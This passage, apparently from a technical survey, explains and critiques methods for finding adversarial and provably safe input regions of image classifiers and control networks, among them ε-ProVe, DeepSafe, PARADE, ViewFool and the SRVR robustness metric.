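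### Results on control networks

Marzari and colleagues tested small networks with two inputs, robot-navigation networks with 22 inputs, and ACAS Xu. ACAS Xu is a set of 45 networks that advise a drone how to turn to avoid another aircraft, based on five inputs such as the other aircraft's distance and direction. The reference shares for the two-input networks come from an exact method, and those for the other networks come from a million random samples.

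| Network | Safe boxes | Safe share found | Reference share | Time for ε-ProVe | Time for reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, no. 20 | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% | 0.4 s | 234 min |
| Two inputs, no. 68 | 252 | 31.07% | 31.72% | 0.3 s | 210 min |
| Navigation, no. 1 | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% | 60.6 s | 0.6 s |
| Navigation, no. 3 | 845 | 52.95% | 55.93% | 75.5 s | 0.4 s |
| ACAS Xu 2.1 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25% | 26.9 s | 0.6 s |

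Dividing the domain into boxes is much faster than exact enumeration. Plain sampling estimates the safe share even faster, but it doesn't find the boundaries of the regions. The small shortfalls in the boxes' coverage matter more when a network is nearly always safe. On ACAS Xu 2.1, sampling estimates the unsafe share at 0.75%, while the boxes leave out 2.53% of the domain, more than three times as much.

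As a check, Marzari and colleagues ran an exact method on all 252 boxes for network no. 68. They found violations in only two boxes, covering 0.03% and 0.05% of their volume, below the permitted 0.5%.

The rule for placing cuts strongly affects the number of boxes. On ACAS Xu 2.1, cutting along randomly chosen inputs produced more than 20,000 boxes and took over four minutes. Placing each cut where it best separated the safe samples from the unsafe ones produced the 2,462 boxes in the table.

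For two viewing angles, the method saves little computation, since one test with 3,500 samples needs almost as many runs as Hamdi and Ghanem's entire map, which took about 4,000. The 2,462 safe boxes for ACAS Xu 2.1 alone account for 8.6 million runs. That is a large number, but a fine grid over eight parameters is infeasible.

### Regions proposed from labelled data

ε-ProVe needs someone to state the correct output for the domain in advance. DeepSafe, the 2017 method of Gopinath and colleagues, instead infers it from labelled data. It groups the data with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres and then moves each centre to the average of its points. If a cluster contains several labels, DeepSafe splits it again, until every cluster has only one. It then shrinks each cluster's radius to the average distance of its points from the centre.

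Within that radius, DeepSafe assumes that the cluster's label is correct and runs the verifier Reluplex once for each wrong label. DeepSafe can therefore prove a region safe against some mistakes even if Reluplex finds others or runs out of time. For a network that reads traffic lights, a proof that it never labels a green light red would be useful even if it sometimes labels one yellow.

Gopinath and colleagues clustered about 2.7 million labelled inputs for one ACAS Xu network, which gave 7,100 clusters with more than one point. They checked the 40 densest, with a limit of 12 hours each. They proved 18 safe against every wrong label and nine against some. Three produced no result in time, and six contained inputs with a different label. These outcomes account for 36 of the 40. When they limited how the inputs could vary and checked again, four of the six still contained errors. Experts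 on the system considered these errors real but minor borderline cases. On MNIST, the verifier found adversarial examples in all ten clusters checked.

For ACAS Xu, Gopinath and colleagues formed clusters using Euclidean distance, but Reluplex can only handle distances measured as a sum of changes along each axis. In five dimensions, the region it checks has only about 5% of the volume of a Euclidean ball of the same radius. DeepSafe therefore proves statements about small, scattered regions near the data, whereas ε-ProVe makes weaker statements about most of a domain.

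### From an output back to its inputs

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of inputs that the network maps into it. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) approximates the preimage from inside and outside using a verifier's linear bounds. Points where the lower bound on a label's lead is positive lie in that label's preimage, and points where the upper bound is negative lie outside it. In the two-neuron network, the earlier lower bound of −x₁ on A's lead places the left half of the square with half-side 1/2 in A's preimage, but the true preimage also contains the interior of the right half.

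*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) criticises ε-ProVe for splitting regions into too many pieces, sometimes until memory runs out. Its replacement, RF-ProVe, labels 20,000 random points and fits many shallow decision trees to them. Each tree divides the domain into boxes, and RF-ProVe collects the boxes whose points all have the desired output. If a box contains too few points, RF-ProVe tests it on new samples. It stops when the accepted boxes cover a target share of the preimage.

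They compared it with ε-ProVe and the proof-based method PREMAP on an aircraft collision avoidance system (VCAS) and three simulated control tasks. Each table cell gives the number of boxes, the share of the preimage covered and the time taken.

| Task | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 15; 90.8%; 12.8 s | 122; 90.5%; 0.65 s | 15; 90.5%; 0.3 s |
| Cartpole | 66; 75.5%; 32 s | 72; 76.5%; 2 s | 22; 76.8%; 4.5 s |
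| Lunarlander | 97; 75.1%; 85 s | 440; 76.5%; 12 s | 42; 75.6%; 59 s |
| Dubinsrejoin | 1,002; 78.7%; 656 s | 4,929; 85.0%; 260 s | 136; 90.1%; 66 s |

RF-ProVe's boxes are much easier to read, and at most 0.3% of their volume was wrong, but its formal guarantee is less secure. The boxes may overlap, but the proof adds their volumes as if they didn't, so failures could make up a larger share of the combined region than of any one box. RF-ProVe also accepts a box without new samples if the box already holds enough training points, even though the tree chose it because those same points looked good. Semantic parameters would supply the meaning that makes a region useful for safety analysis, which Marzari and colleagues argue boxes of pixel values lack. They left MNIST and CIFAR10 out of their experiments for this reason.

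Trees can also be used to choose the cuts, with a verifier providing the proof. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, assume that the inputs follow a bell-shaped distribution and repeatedly take the most probable undecided box. They sample points from it, favouring those near the boundary between safe and unsafe, then fit a tree to the samples and run a verifier on each resulting box. The total probability of the boxes proved safe is a lower bound on the probability of safe behaviour, and 1 minus the total for the boxes proved unsafe is an upper bound.

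On nine ACAS Xu networks, the two limits were between 1.5 and 7.6 percentage points apart. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, they were between 8 and 65 points apart, partly because the runs dropped boxes with less than 0.1% of the probability. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still become unmanageable as inputs are added.

A box doesn't need to be pure if it is only used to find training points. In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) train networks to recognise states from which a controlled system will stay safe. They use decision trees to find boxes where a network wrongly approves a state, draw points from those boxes, check each point and retrain on the real errors. Harmless points in a box only waste samples. On a robot-arm task with six state variables, this produced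 a verified network after about 2,100 rounds of training, while drawing points from the whole domain did not produce one within 5,000. With two variables the difference was smaller, at about 1,560 rounds against 1,930. Clement and colleagues found that the boxes worked less well for balancing a pole on a cart, where they fitted the curved boundary of the failures poorly.

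## Finding regions compared with finding single adversarial examples

Clement and colleagues needed boxes only to search for individual errors. Other researchers want to find the box itself, because individual errors, however many, cannot settle some claims about a classifier.

### What each result establishes

One misclassified view disproves the claim that a network recognises a teapot from every angle. But it doesn't show how often a camera would capture a misclassified view, because any exact pair of viewing angles has probability zero if the angles follow a smooth probability distribution.

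If we knew a limit on how fast the classifier's scores change with the view, we could extend a single adversarial example to a small region around it. Suppose a wrong label's score exceeds the true label's by 2 at some view, and this difference changes by at most 0.5 per degree in any direction. The classifier is then wrong at every view less than 4° away. Such limits are hard to compute for a renderer and a network together, so researchers usually have to search outward from the example.

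An adversarial box D gives the extent directly. If p(u) is the probability density of the views that a particular camera records, the chance that a view falls in the box is

∫_D p(u) du.

Suppose a classifier fails everywhere in a box with azimuths from 100° to 130° and elevations from 60° to 80°, which covers 1.7% of Hamdi and Ghanem's semantic space. If a ground robot sees objects from every azimuth equally often, at elevations that follow a normal distribution with a mean of 20° and a standard deviation of 10°, about 3 in a million of its views fall in the box. For a drone that also sees every azimuth equally often, but at elevations spread evenly between 50° and 90°, 1 in 24 views do. Both figures are lower limits on the chance of failure, because the classifier may also fail outside the box.

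The calculation assumes that every view in the box fails. If a box is adversarial only on average, the few views the classifier gets right could be the ones the camera records most often.

Failing to find an adversarial example is weak evidence that none exists. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, examined several published defences that had seemed to stop attacks on ImageNet networks. Other researchers had already found that these defences made the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the errors. When Ford and colleagues added random noise to the images, the defended networks did no better than an undefended one. A box judged robust by the network's average performance can also contain failures, and only a verifier can establish that a range contains none.

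### How distance depends on volume

The noise test worked because the volume of errors around a picture is related to the distance of the nearest one. Take a correctly classified picture and add Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel value by an independent random amount with standard deviation σ. Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, and that a share μ of the noisy pictures lies beyond it. Ford and colleagues give the distance from the original picture to the nearest error as

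d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. For μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 2.33σ away.

This formula does not depend on the number of pixels, because only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move a picture across it, and that component has standard deviation σ in any number of dimensions. The noise's total length does grow, because each dimension adds its own random amount, and is typically σ√n in n dimensions.

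| Space | Dimensions | Typical noise length | Noise length ÷ distance to nearest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two viewing angles | 2 | 1.4σ | 0.6 |
| Eight semantic parameters | 8 | 2.8σ | 1.2 |
| CIFAR10 picture | 3,072 | 55σ | 24 |
| 224 by 224 colour picture | 150,528 | 388σ | 167 |

For the large picture, 99 of 100 noisy copies are classified correctly, yet there is an error 167 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is. Szegedy and colleagues had found that computed changes fool a classifier far more easily than much larger random ones. The formula's explanation of this does not require small pockets of error, since a flat boundary would produce the same effect.

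Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula fits them. For each test picture from CIFAR10 and ImageNet, they found the noise level that causes a 1% error rate and ran an attack to find a nearby error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. The fit was worst for an adversarially trained CIFAR10 network, whose errors were farther away than predicted.

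The formula can be inaccurate for a single picture. Adding noise with σ = 0.08 to a photograph of a panda made an ImageNet network classify it as "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest poodle error is at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. Both distances are far smaller than the length of the noise, which was about 31. But an attack that could produce any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

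The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality applies to boundaries of any shape. If a share μ < 1/2 of the noisy pictures are errors, at least half of the noisy pictures lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This bound does not apply to the original picture. For example, the errors could all lie outside a sphere around the original that is just large enough to contain most of the noisy pictures. In 150,528 dimensions, the original would then be almost 390σ from the nearest error, although half of its noisy copies would be less than 2σ from one.

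The theorem also limits what sampling can achieve in pixel space. For the median noisy picture to be 10σ from the nearest error, the error rate in noise must be below 10⁻²³, which is too low to confirm by drawing random pictures. For small pixel changes, it is therefore better to look for errors with a directed attack and rule them out with a verifier.

### The consequence for viewing angles

The same formula holds for two viewing angles, but there 2.33σ is larger than a typical deviation. Suppose a camera's azimuth and elevation each vary around the intended view with a standard deviation of 5°, and the classifier fails on the 1% of these views that lie beyond a flat edge. The nearest failure is then 11.6° from the intended view, whereas a typical deviation is 7.1°. An attack limited to changes of 10° would find nothing, but about 300 random views from the camera's distribution would probably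 include a failure.

A low failure rate in semantic space can therefore leave a wide safe margin around most views. A single failure region filling 1% of Hamdi and Ghanem's semantic space could be a square with sides of 19°, far from most other views. But the isoperimetric inequality sets only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest failure, so the same 1% could be split into a thousand small regions, with one close to almost every view. Describing the failure regions distinguishes these cases in a way that measuring their total volume does not.

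Robustness to small pixel changes also does not guarantee robustness to changes in a semantic parameter such as contrast. In one of Ford and colleagues' tests, adversarial training made a CIFAR10 network more resistant to small attacks but lowered its accuracy from about 85% to 55% under the most severe contrast change. Changing this one parameter alters many pixels at once, so a high-contrast or low-contrast copy of an image can lie far outside the small pixel neighbourhood used in training.

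### Voting among nearby pictures

Some adversarial examples fool the network only within a small region, which suggests a defence. Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, classify random points from a small cube around the input and return the most common label. They choose the cube's size so that accuracy on ordinary pictures does not fall. On MNIST and CIFAR10, this method was much harder to fool with existing attacks than the plain network.

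With two labels and a flat boundary, the vote over the cube would never change the label. The cube is symmetric about the input, so more than half of it lies on the input's side of the boundary. The vote can correct an error only where the boundary bends or several labels meet. Many attacks stop as soon as the label changes, so the picture they produce is barely past the boundary. The vote there is almost tied, and a slight bend is enough to decide it.

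An attacker can respond by moving the picture further into the adversarial region. *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (He, Li and Song, 2018) does this with an attack called OptMargin. An ordinary attack of this type keeps the change small while making the network misclassify one picture. OptMargin also makes the network misclassify several slightly shifted copies, so that the surrounding points get a wrong label too. Its examples got past the cube vote. But He, Li and Song also measured the distances to boundaries in many directions, and found that the surroundings of these examples still differed from those of ordinary pictures.

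OptMargin outputs a single image, but it optimises that image so that a sample of nearby images is also misclassified. It does not bound the region of misclassified images or prove that all nearby images are misclassified.

### Attacks from the centre of a proved box

Randomized smoothing is a form of voting that samples points with Gaussian noise instead of from a cube. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the network gives most often to noisy copies of the input. A statistical procedure can then certify, with a chosen level of confidence, a radius within which this label stays the same.

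Dimitrov and colleagues used that radius to test whether PARADE's proved adversarial boxes lead to stronger attacks. They took the midpoint of each box, moving it closer to the original picture if it was more than a set distance away. They measured the radius around this midpoint within which, with 99.5% confidence, the smoothed classifier keeps returning the wrong label. A larger radius means a stronger attack. For comparison, they measured the same radius for the individual attacks that PARADE had used to construct the box, and for the midpoint of a box made by uniform shrinking. The table gives each attack's strength as a percentage of the strength of PARADE's midpoint.

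| Network | Average individual attack | 95th percentile of attacks | Midpoint after uniform shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 8 × 200 | 29% | 53% | 55% |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 16% | 44% | 38% |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 18% | 51% | 59% |
| CIFAR10, ConvSmall | 48% | 61% | 53% |
| CIFAR10, ConvBig | 25% | 37% | 26% |

Dimitrov and colleagues summarise these results as an advantage of 2 to 6 times over the alternatives. That range fits the comparison with the average attack, but PARADE's midpoint is only about 1.6 to 2.7 times as strong as the 95th-percentile attack, and an attacker with thousands of examples could pick out a strong one.

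Part of the gain requires no verifier, because uniform shrinking does not move the midpoint of the first box around the attacks. On the MNIST networks, this midpoint is two to three times as strong as the average attack, but on CIFAR10 it is hardly stronger. PARADE's uneven shrinking moves the midpoint and multiplies its strength by a further 1.7 to 3.8.

Two choices in the experiment favour PARADE. Dimitrov and colleagues picked the noise level that made PARADE's midpoints strongest and used it for every method, because tuning it for each individual attack would have taken too much computation. They also computed all the attacks on the plain network. An attack aimed directly at the smoothed classifier might do better, but they did not include one. The result still supports their explanation that the midpoint is strong because adversarial examples are denser around it.

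### A region that fails only on average

A second test shows what can go wrong without a proof. Dimitrov and colleagues adapted an earlier method by Athalye and colleagues, which judges a range of transformations by the share of random samples that fool the network. The adapted version looks for a large box with a high share of adversarial samples and accepts it if that share is at least 90%.

They applied it to MNIST digits rotated by up to 10°, scaled by up to 15% and slightly sheared. It produced 24 boxes, in which 95.5% of samples were adversarial on average. PARADE proved 44 boxes adversarial on the same task. Dimitrov and colleagues then took one corner of each of the 24 boxes and sampled a smaller box there, with sides a tenth as long. In 14 of these smaller boxes, fewer than half the samples were adversarial, and in nine of those, none were.

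With three parameters, such a corner has only 0.1³, or 0.1%, of the box's volume, so it can be free of errors without noticeably affecting the average. Each of these corners was the one closest to the unchanged picture, where the network is most likely to be right. A rotation that starts at zero and grows may well enter the box near that corner, so the box gives a false idea of how small a change causes the failure. A proved box cannot have this problem, because the proof covers every corner.

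### Learning a distribution of bad viewpoints

Some methods return a probability distribution from which one can draw new failures, rather than a point or a box. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) does this for camera viewpoints, using six parameters: three angles of rotation and three distances by which the camera moves. It uses a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network trained on pictures of an object from known positions that can then render it from new ones. This allows tests on real objects that have no existing three-dimensional model.

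ViewFool looks for the distribution p that maximises

E_p[loss] + λH(p).

The loss is high when the classifier gives little confidence to the true class. The entropy H(p), weighted by λ, is larger when the distribution is more spread out. Without the entropy term, the best distribution would put all its probability on the worst viewpoint, and the method would be a pointwise search.

The entropy H(p) corresponds to volume in a box search. If p is uniform over a box, H(p) is the logarithm of the box's volume, so the objective becomes the average loss in the box plus λ times that logarithm. Dong and colleagues instead use a bell-shaped distribution, squeezed to fit within fixed limits on each parameter. It has a mean and a spread for each of the six parameters, so it is described by 12 numbers, as is a six-dimensional box. Like an axis-aligned box, it treats the parameters as independent, so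 it also fits slanted failure regions badly.

At each step, ViewFool draws 50 viewpoints from a distribution, renders an image from each and runs the classifier on the images. It then moves the mean of the distribution towards viewpoints with a high loss and adjusts the spread. Computing exact gradients through the renderer would need more than 300 GB of graphics memory for a 400-by-400-pixel image. ViewFool runs the classifier 5,000 times in 100 steps. Hamdi and Ghanem's black-box algorithm, which evaluates the corners of a box, would need about 102,000 runs for 800 steps with six parameters.

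Dong and colleagues tested ViewFool on 100 3D models of objects from ImageNet classes, using a NeRF copy of each model made from 100 pictures. The table gives the success rates when the camera could both move and turn. The last column gives the rates on pictures of the original models instead of their NeRF copies.

| Network | λ | Views drawn from p | Central view of p | Central view, original model |
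|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0 | 92.0% | 96% | 87% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.01 | 88.8% | 98% | 91% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0 | 85.0% | 91% | 77% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.01 | 82.1% | 92% | 88% |

The entropy term spreads the distribution and makes its samples slightly less successful, but the central view carries over better to the original model, by 4 objects in 100 for ResNet-50 and 11 for ViT-B/16. As with PARADE's midpoints, a point surrounded by other failures is more likely to remain a failure after a small change. When the camera could move but not turn, the gains were only one or two objects.

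ViewFool selects p to contain failures, and no real camera follows that distribution, so an 89% success rate does not mean that the classifier fails on 89% of views. Random search already reached 54% for ResNet-50 within the permitted ranges, which include many unusual views. ViewFool also gives no bounds within which every view fails.

*SADA* (2018), short for "semantic adversarial diagnostic attacks", applies the same idea to object detection, self-driving cars and drone racing. It uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates semantic parameters and another tries to distinguish them from parameters known to cause failures. The first network improves until the two sets are hard to tell apart. It can follow a curved or slanted failure region that a box would fit poorly, but an engineer can't read tolerances from its weights. *SADA* reports promising results on all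 three tasks. As with ViewFool, engineers still have to run each generated setting to confirm that it causes a failure.

### Training on the distributions

One bell-shaped distribution can describe only one cluster of failures well. In *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) plotted the loss over two camera angles and found several separate failure regions. Their method, GMVFool, therefore uses a mixture of several such distributions.

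With five components, views drawn from the mixture fooled ResNet-50 91.56% of the time, compared with 91.50% for ViewFool. The mixture's entropy was −0.69, compared with −10.14 for ViewFool's distribution. The entropy of a uniform distribution is the logarithm of its volume, so an increase of 9.45 corresponds to a volume about 13,000 times as large, assuming natural logarithms. Five separate copies of ViewFool's distribution would add at most ln 5, or about 1.6, to the entropy, so most of the increase must come from wider components, unless it reflects how the entropy was estimated.

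Ruan and colleagues used these distributions for adversarial training. They alternated between updating the distributions to find views with a high loss and training the classifier on views drawn from them, mixed with ordinary ImageNet pictures. Updating the distributions for every object each time would be slow, so after the first round they updated them for one object per class. They also let objects of the same class share distributions, because they found that different sofas, for instance, had similar failure regions.

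They trained on nine objects from each of 100 classes and tested on the tenth. The table gives accuracy on views that GMVFool selected to fool the network.

| Training | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures only | 9.0% | 29.1% |
| Random views added | 33.5% | 67.3% |
| Views from ViewFool added | 58.8% | 82.0% |
| Views from GMVFool added | 59.6% | 83.1% |

Searching for bad views helps, although random views alone give about half of the improvement for ResNet-50 and 70% for ViT-B/16. Replacing one bell curve with a mixture of several adds only about one percentage point. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures hardly changed.

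The benefit was usually smaller on other collections. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 57.4% to 65.9% on a set of objects photographed from many sides, but only from 35.9% to 37.4% on ObjectNet, a set of household objects in unusual positions. On real videos, its accuracy rose by 5.5 points for cameras and by less than one point for shoes and chairs. The training therefore removes many of the failures this kind of search finds, but far fewer of the errors networks make on other pictures.

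*Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023), an extended version of the work, adds a certificate based on randomized smoothing. The method applies noise to the six camera parameters instead of the pixels and certifies a ball of viewpoints around a starting view. After adversarial training, the average certified radius for ResNet-50 rose from 0.105 to 0.150 on a rescaled measure of viewpoint. Ruan and colleagues translate a radius of 0.1 into changes of up to 3°, 18° and 7° in the three angles. Because the region is a ball, not a box, only one parameter at a time can reach its limit.

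This certificate works with large networks, for which proofs about camera motion are not yet feasible. However, it applies to the smoothed classifier, which averages the network's answers over many nearby views. A system with only one photograph can't compute that average because it can't produce the other views. Smoothing with pixel noise avoids this problem, since the noise can be added to a single photograph.

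### Starting points and cost

Many region finders start from an attack's results, so they do not replace attacks. PARADE, for instance, searches for geometric attacks by drawing 15,000 random samples for three parameters and 50,000 for four. On the largest CIFAR10 network, the attacks succeeded on only 25 of the 60 correctly classified images. PARADE gave no result for the other 35, which may be robust or may have failures that the attacks missed.

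Starting from attacks also limits where the region can be. PARADE's final box always lies inside its initial box, so it can't include parts of the failure region that no attack reached. Hamdi and Ghanem's algorithms likewise need a new starting view for each separate failure region, while ε-ProVe needs only a domain.

Finding a region often takes much more computation than finding a single adversarial example. The fast method of Goodfellow and colleagues needs one gradient per picture, whereas PARADE takes about two minutes per pixel region on the largest CIFAR10 network and about 20 minutes per geometric region. For viewpoint methods, Ruan and colleagues report eight hours per object for ViewFool on one graphics processor and three minutes for GMVFool, which uses a faster version of NeRF.

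The right tool therefore depends on the question:

| Question | Suitable tool | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Can the classifier fail within these limits? | Pointwise search | Finding nothing settles nothing |
| How often will this camera meet a failure? | Random views from the camera's own distribution | Gives a rate but no boundaries |
| How far does a known failure extend? | Box grown or shrunk around it, with a check of the interior | Misses separate failures |
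| Is every view in this range classified correctly? | Verifier | May give no answer |
| Where in the domain does the classifier fail? | Division into boxes, or a full map for two parameters | Can miss small failures |
| Which views should be added to the training data? | Learned distribution of failures | Includes some harmless views |

Sampling gives the failure rate of one camera directly, so regions are unnecessary. They become useful when the camera or its mounting may change, because the same boxes can be combined with a new distribution without running the network again.

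After a region search, an attack can also test a box that is thought to be robust but has not been proven so, by searching only within that box for failures between the sampled points. Any failure it finds disproves the claim that the whole box is robust and gives the next region search a starting point.

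## What region finding has shown about image classifiers

Hamdi and Ghanem used their algorithms to compare four networks by the size of their robust regions. They took 100 object models from ShapeNet, a public library of three-dimensional shapes, with ten from each of ten classes: aeroplane, bathtub, bench, bottle, chair, cup, piano, rifle, toilet and vase. The networks were AlexNet, VGG-11, ResNet50 and InceptionV3, all trained on ImageNet. They were designed between 2012 and 2015, so later studies give a better picture of current models. Hamdi and Ghanem first mapped each network's output for each shape over azimuth and elevation, which took 1.6 million runs, and then grew boxes over the same two angles.

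### Traps in confident areas

InceptionV3's maps of a chair and a cup both contain semantic traps. The traps are easier to see in the map of the chair, which has the more complex shape. Hamdi and Ghanem conclude that more confident networks tend to create adversarial regions inside their confident ones.

The maps are better evidence that traps exist than that they are linked to confidence. Hamdi and Ghanem did not count the traps or measure their area, and they compared only four networks. Confidence also changes how a trap looks. For example, a classifier with two labels might give the right label a raw score 2 above the wrong one on most views and 2 below it in one patch. Its confidence in the right label is then 0.88 outside the patch and 0.12 inside. Doubling every raw score changes these confidences to 0.98 and 0.02, which makes the patch look much more like a trap, although every label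 stays the same and the patch hasn't grown. A map of right and wrong labels would remove this effect.

### Failures that several networks share

Hamdi and Ghanem also averaged each class's maps over its ten shapes and over the networks to cancel the peculiarities of each network and keep the effect of the training data. Some areas of low confidence remained, and they took these as signs of viewing angles that are rare in ImageNet. On this reading, the map for cups suggests that ImageNet has few or no pictures of cups from certain angles.

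Averaging the networks' maps cannot isolate the effect of the training data. Suppose each map is the sum of a part common to all the networks and a part specific to that network. If the specific parts are independent, averaging four maps only halves their standard deviation, and it leaves the common part unchanged. The common part includes the effects of ImageNet, the renderer, the ten object models and the list of labels. ImageNet has separate labels for "cup" and "coffee mug", for instance, so a low score for "cup" could mean that all four networks classified the object as a coffee mug. Some views also hide the evidence for the class, as when the body of a cup hides its handle. Hamdi and Ghanem attribute the symmetry of the averaged maps to the symmetry of the objects.

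More recent models also share errors that seem to come from the pictures. *Ultimate3D* (2026) shows examples in which three multimodal models, after extra training on camera positions, all misjudged which way an object was facing. In some, the object's front and back look almost the same. In others, the true angle is within a few degrees of the border between two answers, or there is little sign that the camera is above or below the object. These examples were selected, and the models had to name an orientation instead of a class.

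A direct test would compare the map with estimates of how many ImageNet pictures show cups from each angle. Hamdi and Ghanem did not do this. Their averaged maps can suggest which angles to check, but they don't establish that ImageNet lacks pictures from those angles.

### The Semantic Robustness Volume Ratio

To compare networks by a single number, Hamdi and Ghanem defined the Semantic Robustness Volume Ratio, or SRVR:

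SRVR = E[volume of D] / (volume of Ω).

D is the robust box grown from a starting point u₀, and E is the average over shapes and over starting points drawn from the whole semantic space Ω. The experiments instead used the same four starting points for every shape and averaged the volumes found by the paper's three algorithms. With 100 shapes, each network's score is the average volume of 1,200 boxes.

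The table gives the scores next to the top-1 error, the share of ImageNet pictures for which a network's first choice is wrong. The third column converts each score into a square of the same area on the map.

| Network | SRVR | Side of the square | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8.87% | 57° | 43.45% |
| VGG-11 | 9.72% | 59° | 30.98% |
| ResNet50 | 16.79% | 78° | 23.85% |
| InceptionV3 | 7.92% | 53° | 22.55% |

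Of the four networks, InceptionV3 makes the fewest errors on ImageNet but has the lowest SRVR. Hamdi and Ghanem conclude that an accurate network is not necessarily semantically robust, and that researchers should measure semantic robustness separately. SRVR rises with accuracy among the other three networks, so only InceptionV3 supports this conclusion.

It is easy to mistake SRVR for the share of views that a network recognises. Suppose that a network's robust views form separate boxes that take up shares p₁, p₂, … of the space, and that the algorithm returns the whole box around any starting point inside one. A random starting point lands in box i with probability pᵢ and then contributes pᵢ to the average. A starting point outside all the boxes contributes almost nothing. The expected score is therefore

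p₁² + p₂² + …

A single box covering 41% of the space scores 16.8%, the same as ResNet50. Dividing that area into two equal boxes lowers the score to 8.4%, close to InceptionV3's. Two networks could therefore fail on the same number of views and still have scores that differ by a factor of two, because one has a narrow strip of failures across the middle. That distinction may be useful for a moving camera.

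The highest possible score is also unclear. Since most of the boxes are squares, a box that stops growing at the edge of the semantic space can measure at most 100° by 100°, so even a perfect network would score no more than 28%. If the box grows past the edge, its volume includes views outside the space. Hamdi and Ghanem advise against drawing strong conclusions from the absolute values and recommend comparing networks instead.

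### How far the comparison holds

The choice of shapes may have favoured ResNet50, because Hamdi and Ghanem kept only shapes that ResNet recognised well enough. Suppose two equally good networks each recognise half of a large collection of shapes from 30% of views, and never recognise the other half. If their successes are independent and we keep only the shapes that the first network recognises, the first averages 30% on those shapes and the second averages 15%. Selection alone would then make the first network look twice as good, which is about the gap between ResNet50 and InceptionV3. Real networks tend to recognise the same shapes, so the true effect is probably smaller, but we can't estimate it from Hamdi and Ghanem's results.

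Ollikka had a similar problem and handled it better. The experiment used EfficientNet, a strong vision network, to choose objects and poses, including poses that EfficientNet got wrong. The researchers therefore left EfficientNet out of the comparison and reported separate results for the pictures of rotated objects that it had classified correctly. People were nearly 100% accurate on those pictures and the best of the other networks reached 82%, so the conclusion did not depend on pictures chosen to fool a network.

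Researchers still use classifiers to filter their test objects. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) started with 46,207 object models and dropped those with fewer than 10% of their views classified correctly, as well as those for which no class was a clear favourite. This left 14,789 objects, about a third. Accuracy on a set filtered this way is likely to be higher than on the full collection.

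The four starting points add another uncertainty. ShapeNet's models have a common orientation, so each starting point shows all ten chairs from the same side. If a network is weak at one of these four views, adding more chairs won't average the weakness out. Drawing the starting points at random for each shape, as the definition of SRVR requires, would have avoided this.

Hamdi and Ghanem averaged the three algorithms' scores because the algorithms return different regions. An algorithm that tends to return large boxes has more influence on this average. They don't report separate scores, so readers can't tell whether all three algorithms rank the networks in the same order. The boxes may also contain traps, because the algorithms evaluate only the corners. Measuring in raw angles also gives too much weight to views from above.

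The published scores have no error bars. For a rough estimate, suppose the average box volume varies between shapes with a standard deviation equal to its mean. With 100 independent shapes, each score then has a standard error of a tenth of its value. The difference between AlexNet and InceptionV3 is 0.95 points, with a standard error of about 1.2, so it could easily be chance. The difference between ResNet50 and VGG-11 is 7.07 points, with a standard error of about 1.9. These standard errors could be too high, since all the networks were tested on the same shapes, or too low, since shapes in a class resemble one another.

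ResNet50's lead is therefore probably too large to be chance, but the selection of shapes may explain much of it. Selection by ResNet less obviously explains why InceptionV3 scored lower than AlexNet and VGG-11, since it gave neither of them a direct advantage. InceptionV3 makes about half as many errors as AlexNet on ImageNet, but there is no sign that this greater accuracy gave it larger robust boxes. The evidence still supports that finding and the existence of failure patches inside areas of high confidence, but not the exact ranking or the diagnosis of gaps in ImageNet.

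### Viewpoint and pose in later models

Hamdi and Ghanem proposed a public challenge in which researchers would train on some labelled robust and adversarial regions and test on hidden ones, but other researchers do not seem to have adopted SRVR. Ruan and colleagues, who trained classifiers on learned distributions of viewpoints, cite the region search as earlier work but report accuracy and attack success rates instead of SRVR. The most similar recent measure is the interval that Yang and colleagues compute for a change described in words. Most studies of current models measure performance at chosen views or search for the worst view.

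*Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) studied foundation models, large networks whose internal description of a picture serves as the input to other programs. The study resembles Hamdi and Ghanem's sweeps around a single object, but on a much larger scale. It rendered 3D models of 8,200 household objects at 72 azimuths each, 5° apart, producing 590,400 pictures, and also used real photographs of about 19,000 objects. It found that the internal description is unstable at some viewpoints, which significantly affects the programs that depend on it.

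An average over ten classes, like the published SRVR, can hide a model's poor performance on some of them. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) found that foundation models generally mark out objects less well as the distance between viewpoints grows. DINOv3 was usually the best model, but at the greatest distance it was among the worst for coat racks and guitar stands.

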